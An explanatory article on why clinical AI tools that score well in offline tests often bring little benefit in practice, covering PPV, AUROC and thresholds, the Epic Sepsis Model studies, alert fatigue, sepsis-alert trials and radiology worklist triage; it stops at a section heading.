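# Why AI systems that pass their tests fail in everyday work

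## How AI systems are tested, and what lies between a correct output and a benefit

Developers usually test an AI system before anyone relies on it. They run it on stored data, such as the records of past patients, or on a fixed set of tasks, and compare its outputs with answers they already have. This is called offline evaluation. Nobody acts on the outputs, so they neither help nor harm anyone.

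Good results in such tests do not reliably carry over to everyday work. Sepsis alerts, which scan hospital records for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection, can rank past patients well by risk and still send nurses mostly false warnings. Coding assistants, which write software on request, can solve most tasks in a standard test without making working programmers faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, concluded that across medicine, strong model performance "has not consistently translated into real-world clinical impact".

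### What the scores measure

The usual offline test for a language model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method that lets anyone compare systems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists mathematics problems, science questions, language puzzles and programming tasks among the popular benchmarks. The score is often the share of tasks the model gets right.

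Many tools in hospitals and courts instead give each person a score and flag those who score high. Such a tool can err by missing a true case or by flagging someone who is not one. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases.

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates all three measures with data on 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies. The test divides the level of a protein in the blood by the volume of the prostate, and the biopsy result is taken as correct. At a cut-off of 0.08, the test flagged 489 of the 499 men who had clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. It left only 263 of the other 1,663 men unflagged, a specificity of 16%. Of the 1,889 men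 it flagged, 489 had clinically significant cancer, a PPV of 26%.

The cut-off is the threshold, the score at which the tool starts to flag. Moving it trades one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 3% |
| 0.08 | 98% | 16% |
| 0.15 | 72% | 57% |

All three rows describe the same test on the same men. A sensitivity figure is therefore nearly useless without its matching specificity, since a tool that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%.

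Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold for acting on a prediction must be based on the consequences of each error, not on a statistical formula. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. A common recommendation is to operate extensively when the probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. When asked, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

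Because the threshold is a choice, researchers like to use one number that does not depend on it, usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that the model scores a random case above a random non-case. With three cases and four non-cases there are twelve such pairs, and if the case has the higher score in nine of them, the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

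ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women recruited after the model was finished. This was an external validation, meaning a test on data from places or times that the developers did not use. But the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even women at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for the larger operation.

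Van Calster and colleagues argue that the AUROC correctly measures ranking, which is all anyone should expect it to measure. They therefore reject some researchers' claim that it is misleading when the condition is rare. They also hold that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful. Both points seem right, and together they mean that a reader who knows only the AUROC cannot work out how many false alarms the staff will get.

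### Why rare conditions bring mostly false alarms

People easily mistake a test's sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, for its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with a positive result who have the disease. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a prostate cancer blood test that comes back positive in about 86% of men who have the disease. The chance that a man with a positive result has cancer also depends on how common the cancer is among the men who take the test. He may well not have it, though many people conclude that he almost certainly does.

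The exact relation takes a few lines. Suppose N people are at risk and a share p of them, the prevalence, has the condition. There are then N × p cases, and the tool flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. There are N × (1 − p) non-cases, and the tool wrongly flags a share of those equal to 1 minus its specificity. PPV is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

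PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Among 1,000 patients, a prevalence of 3% means that 30 have the condition. A tool with a sensitivity of 80% flags 24 of them. With a specificity of 90%, it also flags 97 of the 970 patients who do not have the condition. Staff receive 121 alerts, of which 24 are right, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 20%, or about four false alarms for each true one.

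If half the patients are cases, the same tool's PPV rises to 89%, with 400 true alarms and 50 false ones per 1,000 patients. Test data can contain a much larger share of cases than the place where the tool is used; in the ADNEX data, 49% of the women had a malignant tumour. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable when prevalence changes, though they add that in practice the population can shift them somewhat. But a hospital can learn little about its own PPV from one measured where cases are more common.

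If the tool in the example caught all 30 cases, its PPV would rise only to 24%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead, by raising specificity from 90% to 95%, would lift PPV to 33%. When a condition is rare, nearly everyone is a non-case, so even a small change in how often the tool flags non-cases greatly changes the alert burden, the number of alerts that staff have to handle.

### From a correct output to a benefit

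A correct alarm helps a patient only if someone acts on it. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) draws on a large set of published trials to trace how a test result affects a patient's health. Someone has to consider the result, combine it with other evidence, make a diagnosis, choose a treatment and carry it out. When an AI system's output goes to a person, its benefit depends on much the same sequence.

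Five conditions have to hold, and the losses multiply. Take 100 patients who have the condition and whom the tool has flagged correctly. The shares here are invented:

| Condition | Share that passes | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the tool and see its output | 0.9 | 90 |
| The output adds something they did not know | 0.5 | 45 |
| They believe it and act | 0.3 | 13.5 |
| The organisation has the capacity to follow through | 0.6 | 8.1 |
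| The action works | 0.5 | 4.05 |

Each share applies only to the patients left in the row above. About 4 in 100 benefit, although the tool was right about all 100. If the tool had a sensitivity of 80%, it would miss 20 of the 100, and about 3 would benefit. Perfecting the model would then add less than one patient per hundred to that number, whereas doubling the share of alerts that staff act on would add three.

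An output can be correct and still add nothing. *Quality assessment of diagnostic before-after studies* notes that a test with 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity may change few treatments, for instance because patients are already receiving the best care.

Good tests have also failed to change treatment because doctors did not trust them. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a trial of PET scans in patients with lung cancer who were due for surgical assessment. The scans identified patients whom an operation could not help, but just as many patients had their chests opened because surgeons still preferred to confirm the scan with the standard surgical procedure. In another trial, a fast laboratory test for the cause of chest infections did not speed up treatment because doctors still waited for the slower bacterial results.

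Trusting AI more does not always help, because people can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over their own correct judgement. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a Stanford-Harvard report that cites several studies in which clinicians followed wrong AI recommendations even though they could have detected the errors, and made worse decisions than they would have without AI. AI helps when staff act on its correct outputs and not on the others, which is hard when only 20% of a tool's positive results are correct (a PPV of 20%).

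Developers can most easily overlook a service's capacity to respond, because it has nothing to do with the AI model. A family doctor quoted in *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* said that when a practice has no room to respond to a prediction, "then it just is another burden". Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) model this problem in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*. Suppose 100 people each have a 10% chance of asking for a service unprompted and a 60% chance if the system flags them. Flagging the top 40 produces 30 requests on average. If the service has 40 places, ten go unused and the system should flag more people. If it has ten places and assigns them at random, people with little need take places from people with more, and the system should flag fewer. The right number of people to flag therefore depends on the number of places, which accuracy tests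 don't measure.

The same research includes a simulation based on sepsis data from eight hospitals. In it, a model with an AUROC of 0.806 led to up to 22.8% more true cases receiving care than a model with an AUROC of 0.826. This can happen because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a hospital with limited staff will use only a few of them. The 22.8% depends on assumptions about who responds and who gets served, so it is not a forecast for any real ward, but the simulation does show that the model with the higher AUROC is not necessarily the better choice.

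Then the action itself has to work. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test that is 99% accurate for a disease without an effective treatment. The choice of action also matters. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022) describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. A clinic can respond by double-booking the slot or offering the patient a lift, and these responses affect people quite differently.

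That article also gives the cost of errors in dollars. Nigam Shah's team at Stanford had a model that predicted which hospital patients would probably die within a year, so that doctors could talk with them about the care they wanted. A conversation with the right patient saved about $8,400, and one with the wrong patient cost about $3,300. Shah roughly estimated that the hospital would break even if the model was right one time in three. A tool with a PPV of 20% would therefore lose about $960 per alert. The team then simulated staff shortages and early discharges, both of which reduced the benefit. Following up half of the discharged patients outside the hospital secured 75% of the benefit, with no change to the model.

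Such tools do sometimes help. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* reviewed 44 studies of models in clinical use. Clinical outcomes improved in 22 of them and did not in 10; the other 12 did not evaluate outcomes. Published studies are a poor guide to the overall success rate, since a hospital that stops using a tool may never write it up, but they do show that a model's output can lead to a benefit for patients.

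### Invalid scores, and valid scores without a benefit

When a tool scores well in tests but brings no benefit, people tend to say that it "did not work in the real world", a phrase that covers two different faults.

Sometimes a score was never valid for the setting because the test measured the wrong thing. Such a test has low construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. When construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading". That review covered 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 27% of those benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using tasks that were easy to get.

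Handler reports that nearly half of more than 500 studies of medical AI used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. In one experiment, researchers altered multiple-choice questions so that the correct choice became "none of the other answers". The questions still required the same medical reasoning, but the accuracy of leading models fell, in some cases by more than a third. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, and they may do better. The test is still weak, because a score that can fall by a third when the wording changes is partly measuring something other than medical reasoning.

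In other cases the score was valid, but there was still no benefit. The PET scans identified the right patients, but the step from the scan to the surgeon's decision failed, and a more accurate scanner would not have fixed that.

Measuring accuracy again where the tool is used can distinguish the two faults. If sensitivity or PPV is much lower there than the developers reported, the original test was a poor guide to that setting, and the tool needs a better test and probably a better model. If accuracy holds up but patients are no better off, the problem comes after the output, in whether staff believe it, whether they have the capacity to act on it, or whether the treatment works. A tool can have both faults. Before blaming staff for ignoring a tool, a hospital should check that its alerts were worth acting on.

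### What a randomised trial adds

An accuracy test compares a tool's outputs with the right answers. It includes no patients who went without the tool, so it cannot measure how much difference the tool made. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to care with or without the tool, follow both groups through treatment, and compare their outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to record, and the difference in outcomes reflects the whole pathway, from the first output to the last treatment.

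Intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to have the tool with everyone assigned not to, whether or not staff used it. Comparing only the patients for whom staff used the tool can mislead, because doctors may open it mainly for patients who already worry them, and those patients would have done worse anyway. Including the patients for whom it was not used makes the measured effect smaller. If a tool prevents ten deaths per 100 patients when staff use it, and they use it for half the patients, the measured effect will be five deaths prevented per 100. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to install the tool, because its own staff will not use it every time either.

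Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues note that trials of tests often need samples several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments. The invented figures illustrate why. Of 1,000 patients, 30 have the condition, and the tool flags 24 of them. If 4% of those 24 benefit, researchers have to detect a benefit to about one patient in 1,000.

Changes in clinical decisions may be a poor substitute for changes in patients' health, although they are cheaper to measure. *Systematic review of the effects of care* cites a large sample of randomised trials of diagnostic tests in which the effects on further tests and treatments did not correlate with the effects on patients. Decisions are still worth recording alongside outcomes because they help to explain why a trial finds no effect. The PET researchers could trace their result to the surgeons' preferences only because they had recorded later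 tests and treatments. Few studies of medical AI collect similar data. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found measures of workflow or process in 13 of the 275 publications they charted.

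## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis occurs when the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs are vague. Karandeep Singh, a researcher at Michigan Medicine, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards, but "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not".

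Sepsis looked like an ideal problem for a predictive model. It is deadly but treatable, and starting treatment an hour earlier helps. The data are already in the hospital's computers, because staff record vital signs and laboratory results throughout a patient's stay. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, which gives managers a reason to want a warning system.

Epic Systems makes the medical records software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018, it released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model. The model gives every patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital picks a threshold, and the model triggers an alert when a patient's score reaches it. Version 1 is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into the risk score. Epic built it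 from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

### What Michigan found in 2021

Singh and his colleagues tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team measured 0.63. Random guessing would give 0.5.

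At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, giving it a sensitivity of 33%.

Even most of the 843 correct flags were of little use, because the patient got timely antibiotics anyway in all but 183 of these cases. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* defines timely as before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The 183 patients who were flagged but treated late made up just 7% of all sepsis cases. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one who could have received antibiotics sooner because of the alert.

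Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that doctors and nurses should use a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

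The choice of threshold is only a limited defense of the tool. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher one would have reduced false alarms but caught fewer than a third of the cases, and the AUROC would have been 0.63 at any threshold. The 183 patients are a better defense, since the tool's purpose is to find people whom doctors miss. Whether finding them justified 6,971 alerts depends on what else the staff would have done with the time.

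### How doctors' suspicions got into the score

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong; the two teams had measured different things. Epic counted a stay as sepsis if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals and even departments. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the ones Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use, and it left out scores that came too late to be a warning.

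A related problem was that the model's score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the model's 50 variables included orders for medications such as antibiotics. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score. When the record confirms sepsis a few hours later, the score looks like a successful prediction in a test on stored data, but on the ward the alert only tells the doctor something she already suspects.

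Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data that the model uses to predict it. They measured how much it mattered for version 1, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay and repeated the calculation with earlier and earlier cut-offs:

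| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The last row therefore covers the period when a warning would have been most useful, and in that period the model ranked patients no better than chance. The AUROC fell furthest when the researchers used only scores from before the blood culture order, which doctors often place when their suspicion is already strong.

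Leakage explains only part of the fall. Models also have less information earlier in a stay. The typical record of a septic patient held 22 clinical orders when treatment began, against 79 when the patient met the criteria. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. As a rough estimate, more than half of the fall in Epic's model came from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, and the rest from its dependence on what doctors had already done.

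At Michigan, Epic's model flagged only one in five septic patients before clinicians acted, and 95% of the patients it flagged in that period did not develop sepsis. Epic had told TechTarget in 2021 that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did, and it may have done so for some. In 2024 Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published positive effects on patients, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The last part of this section discusses that different kind of evidence.

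Michigan was also a hard place to predict sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. Very sick patients often look septic even when they don't have sepsis.

### Version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaces the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Epic also changed the training target from a definition of sepsis based on billing codes to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires organ dysfunction as well as signs of a suspected infection. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

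Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had first retrained it locally. To compare the sites fairly, they found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
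| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 on the same patients, at every site and every threshold. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%.

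The leakage problem has shrunk too. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores that came before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The AUROC barely fell when they counted only the scores before the first antibiotic or blood culture order. Counting only those before the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75, still far above the 0.47 of version 1.

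The AUROC is still a poor guide to what staff will experience. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC of the four sites but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. Thresholds also differ too much between hospitals for one to use another's. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer there, but only a local test could have shown how many fewer.

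The model caught fewer than 60% of all sepsis cases, because that figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. These patients had no usable score before onset. At Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model flagged 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all cases. At Emory, where they made up about 10%, the same calculation gives about 54%.

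Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better where more patients arrive with sepsis than develop it in hospital. Results from Mass General Brigham are consistent with this. The AUROC for individual predictions there was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly every patient is at high risk and so is harder to tell apart from the others by score.

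A model's measured accuracy also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues scored one model on the same 198,494 encounters using three standard definitions. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. Two hospitals can therefore report quite different figures for the same model without either having made a mistake. Sepsis-3, as these studies computed it, counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so a septic patient whom both the staff and the model missed doesn't appear in the figures as a miss.

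The onset of Sepsis-3 may also not be the right moment to predict. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Eight cases are few, and clinicians may be more willing to treat early when reading a clear case description than when working on a busy ward. Still, version 2 gave a median warning of 1.9 hours at Emory, so for some patients a model could give a warning before the onset of Sepsis-3 but after a doctor would have started treatment.

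### One model, three scores

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran version 2 for eleven weeks at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, without showing staff the scores (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). They used the general version of the model, not one retrained on local patients. Of 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86, 0.62 or 0.53, depending on how the researchers counted.

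The 0.86 counts each hospitalisation once, even if the model produced hundreds of scores during it. For a patient who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay.

This method overstates the model's accuracy because it relies on hindsight. Nobody on the ward knows in advance which eight hours will precede sepsis. If a septic patient's score was also high two days earlier, the calculation leaves out that false alarm. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so their scores had little time to go high by chance.

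The 0.62 is a per-prediction AUROC. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, the researchers took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They computed an AUROC for each hour since admission and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis 48 hours after arriving. The model scores her once an hour, and her score is above the threshold during the first six hours and the last two before sepsis. This is one success when counted per patient, but when counted per prediction, only two of the eight high scores came within eight hours of sepsis. The other six scores in that eight-hour window were low when they should have been high.

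At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for an initial evaluation, the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that were correct) at Tufts was 14.5% when calculated per patient, but only about 4% when calculated per prediction. That means about six false alerts for every true one by the first measure and 24 by the second.

Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for several hours after one goes off, to spare staff repeated interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model scored 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alarm, and the mute that follows can hide the alerts that matter. For example, if a patient's score crosses the threshold ten hours before onset, the alert counts as false because it is more than eight hours early. The mute then lasts until two hours before onset, and high scores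 during that time do not count as correct alerts.

This way of counting is a bit harsh, because it treats an alert ten hours before onset as worthless, even though a nurse who examined the patient in response might have kept a closer eye on her afterwards. A muted alarm could still be useful in practice, but the 0.53 means that a hospital can't assume its muted system performs like the one in the published tests.

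Wong and colleagues found much higher per-prediction AUROCs at the four health systems, ranging from 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours and from 0.75 to 0.85 within twelve. One likely reason is that those sites had retrained the model on their own patients and Tufts had not. Mass General Brigham had also retrained it and got an AUROC of 0.84 with the same eight-hour horizon as Tufts.

The averaging probably matters too. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. If researchers pool all predictions, many of the comparisons are between a septic patient who has just arrived and a stable patient on day three, and these are easy to get right. The Tufts method leaves them out because it only compares patients who have been in hospital equally long. No study has yet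 separated the effects of retraining and averaging, so it isn't clear how much of the gap each one explains.

The gap matters less to staff than it seems, because the positive predictive value per prediction at the four sites was about the same as at Tufts, at 2% to 4% within four hours and 3% to 5% within twelve. Sepsis is so rare in any period of a few hours that even a model with an AUROC of 0.86 produces mostly false alarms.

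### Alert burden and alert fatigue

In Mass General Brigham's test, which covered nine hospitals over five and a half months, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all encounters at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. That comes to about 250 flagged patients a day, of whom about 29 had or would develop sepsis. Someone would have had to check the other 220 or so, at least briefly.

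In alert fatigue, staff who keep finding nothing wrong learn to dismiss alerts without looking, including the correct ones. According to STAT, version 1 sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals switched them off.

Kamran and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that a PPV of 60% would reasonably balance alert fatigue against better decisions. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's PPV never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds so high that few patients reached them.

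Hospitals can reduce the burden of alerts without a better model. Muting lowers the number of alerts but not the share that are false, and the Tufts results show that it can have drawbacks. Hospitals can also use the score to put a patient on a watchlist for the whole stay, instead of calling someone to the bedside each time. Wong and colleagues found that staff would then have to assess 4 to 8 high scores to find one patient who developed sepsis at some point in the stay, compared with 21 to 35 to find one who developed it within twelve hours. A nurse can also screen the alerts, or a team can do so in a meeting, before they reach a doctor.

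### Do the alerts help patients?

Even a weak predictor can help if it speeds up treatment for a few patients. Researchers have to compare patients with and without the alerts to find out whether it does.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched five databases for studies that did this with AI tools in live use. They found nine. Four were on sepsis, and two of those were randomised.

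In one of the randomised studies, Tarabichi and colleagues assigned 598 adults with sepsis in a single emergency department to standard care or to care with a machine learning alert that also automatically notified a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the standard care group. Over the next 28 days, they spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

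Epic's director of nursing appears to have been referring to this trial when she told Healthcare IT News that MetroHealth, using Epic's model, had given antibiotics almost an hour faster and that its patients "lived longer". The trial doesn't quite support the claim about survival, because days alive and out of hospital increase both when patients survive and when they go home sooner. Still, patients would care about either, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the alert group was healthier to begin with.

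This is compatible with the Michigan results because a model's performance can vary between settings. Version 1 ranked patients better in MetroHealth's emergency department, where its AUROC was 0.77 in a later test. The trial also tested the effect of messaging a pharmacist, who can then start preparing the drug. Nobody can tell from the results how much of the 0.7 hours came from the prediction and how much from the pharmacist. However, The Hospitalist (2022) reports that Epic's model made little difference to the time to antibiotics in a smaller study, which used data from just over 200 emergency patients with sepsis in Louisiana.

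The evidence on deaths is weaker. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after one hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model than before. Dutta and colleagues consider this result prone to bias, because the study used billing codes to identify sepsis and because staff who are looking for sepsis find milder cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 septic patients a year and 20 of them die. After it introduces an alert, it also diagnoses 50 patients with milder cases, 2 of whom die. The death rate falls from 20% to under 15% even though the alert hasn't saved anyone.

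Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed TREWS (the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System), whose results are among the best known. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version predicted septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, a median of 28 hours ahead, with an AUROC of 0.83 on stored data. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes the later clinical study, which ran in five hospitals over two years. The system monitored 590,736 patients and prompted clinicians to confirm or dismiss each alert. Among the 6,877 flagged patients with sepsis whom the researchers analysed, mortality was lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert.

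Every patient in this comparison had an alert. The groups differed in how clinicians responded, which isn't random. Clinicians may confirm an alert more readily when the case is clear-cut, the ward is quiet or the team is unusually attentive, and any of these could affect survival. The researchers could adjust only for differences that the records contained. The study is therefore good evidence that prompt attention goes together with survival, but weaker evidence that installing TREWS saves lives.

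COMPOSER, a deep learning model, is designed to reduce false alarms by returning "indeterminate" instead of a score when a patient differs too much from those in its training data. Singla and colleagues list AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 across intensive care units and emergency departments in two US health systems. COMPOSER's developers then put it into use and reported lower mortality. They used a statistical model of the period before the launch to estimate how many patients would have died afterward without the tool, and compared this estimate with the actual number of deaths. This method accounts for trends that were already under way, but it can't rule out the effects of a new treatment protocol, a change in staffing or a shift in which patients got a sepsis diagnosis at around the same time.

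These two results are the only ones on sepsis mortality in the review by Taj and colleagues, and neither comes from a randomised trial. They chose not to average the two because one concerns what happens when clinicians confirm an alert and the other what happens when a hospital starts using one. Wong and colleagues say they did not design their study of version 2 of Epic's model to measure the model's effect on deaths.

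A better comparison exists for the Advance Alert Monitor, a similar tool that predicts when a ward patient is about to deteriorate for any reason, not just sepsis. Escobar and colleagues studied it as 19 hospitals adopted it in stages, comparing hospitals that had it with those still waiting at the same time. This accounts for changes that affected every hospital at once, though the hospitals did not join in a random order. Among 43,949 hospitalisations that reached the alert level, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower where the system was in use, or about 3 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients. Nurses working remotely reviewed the hourly scores, so ward staff did not have to sort through every alarm.

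## AI that reorders the radiologist's reading queue

Unlike sepsis alerts, triage software for scans gives staff very little extra work, because it mainly changes the order in which radiologists do work they would do anyway. Radiologists normally read non-urgent scans in order of arrival. With worklist triage, software analyses each new scan, flags the ones that look abnormal and moves them up the queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such product in 2018, for strokes in which a clot blocks a large artery.

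The time this saves depends on how long scans wait in the first place. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, used queueing theory to estimate it for the FDA. In their simplest case, scans arrive at random and a single radiologist takes ten minutes over each one on average. She breaks off whatever she is reading when a flagged scan comes in. If T is the average reading time and ρ is the share of her time that reading takes up, the average wait without the software is:

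wait = T × ρ / (1 − ρ)

In a quiet clinic where ρ is 0.3, scans wait about 4 minutes. In a busy one where ρ is 0.8, they wait 40.

Suppose 10% of the scans show the disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%. It then flags about 19% of all scans. Radiologists read the flagged scans first, so the wait for these scans in the busy clinic falls to about 2 minutes. Patients with the disease whom the software misses go behind everyone it flags and wait 49 minutes. On average, patients with the disease now wait about 4 minutes instead of 40. In the quiet clinic they wait about 1 minute instead of 4. Thompson and colleagues give somewhat different savings for the same settings, about an hour in the busy clinic and 2 minutes in the quiet one. By either set of figures, the software helps mainly where scans queue for a long time. It also saves less time when two radiologists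 are on duty.

Reordering does not shorten the average wait over all patients, because the radiologist still reads the same scans at the same speed. Flagged patients wait less only because others wait longer, including those whose disease the software missed. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated triage at a university hospital and looked for ways to keep missed cases from being moved to the end of the queue, where their wait could become "extremely and dangerously long".

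### The LungIMPACT trial

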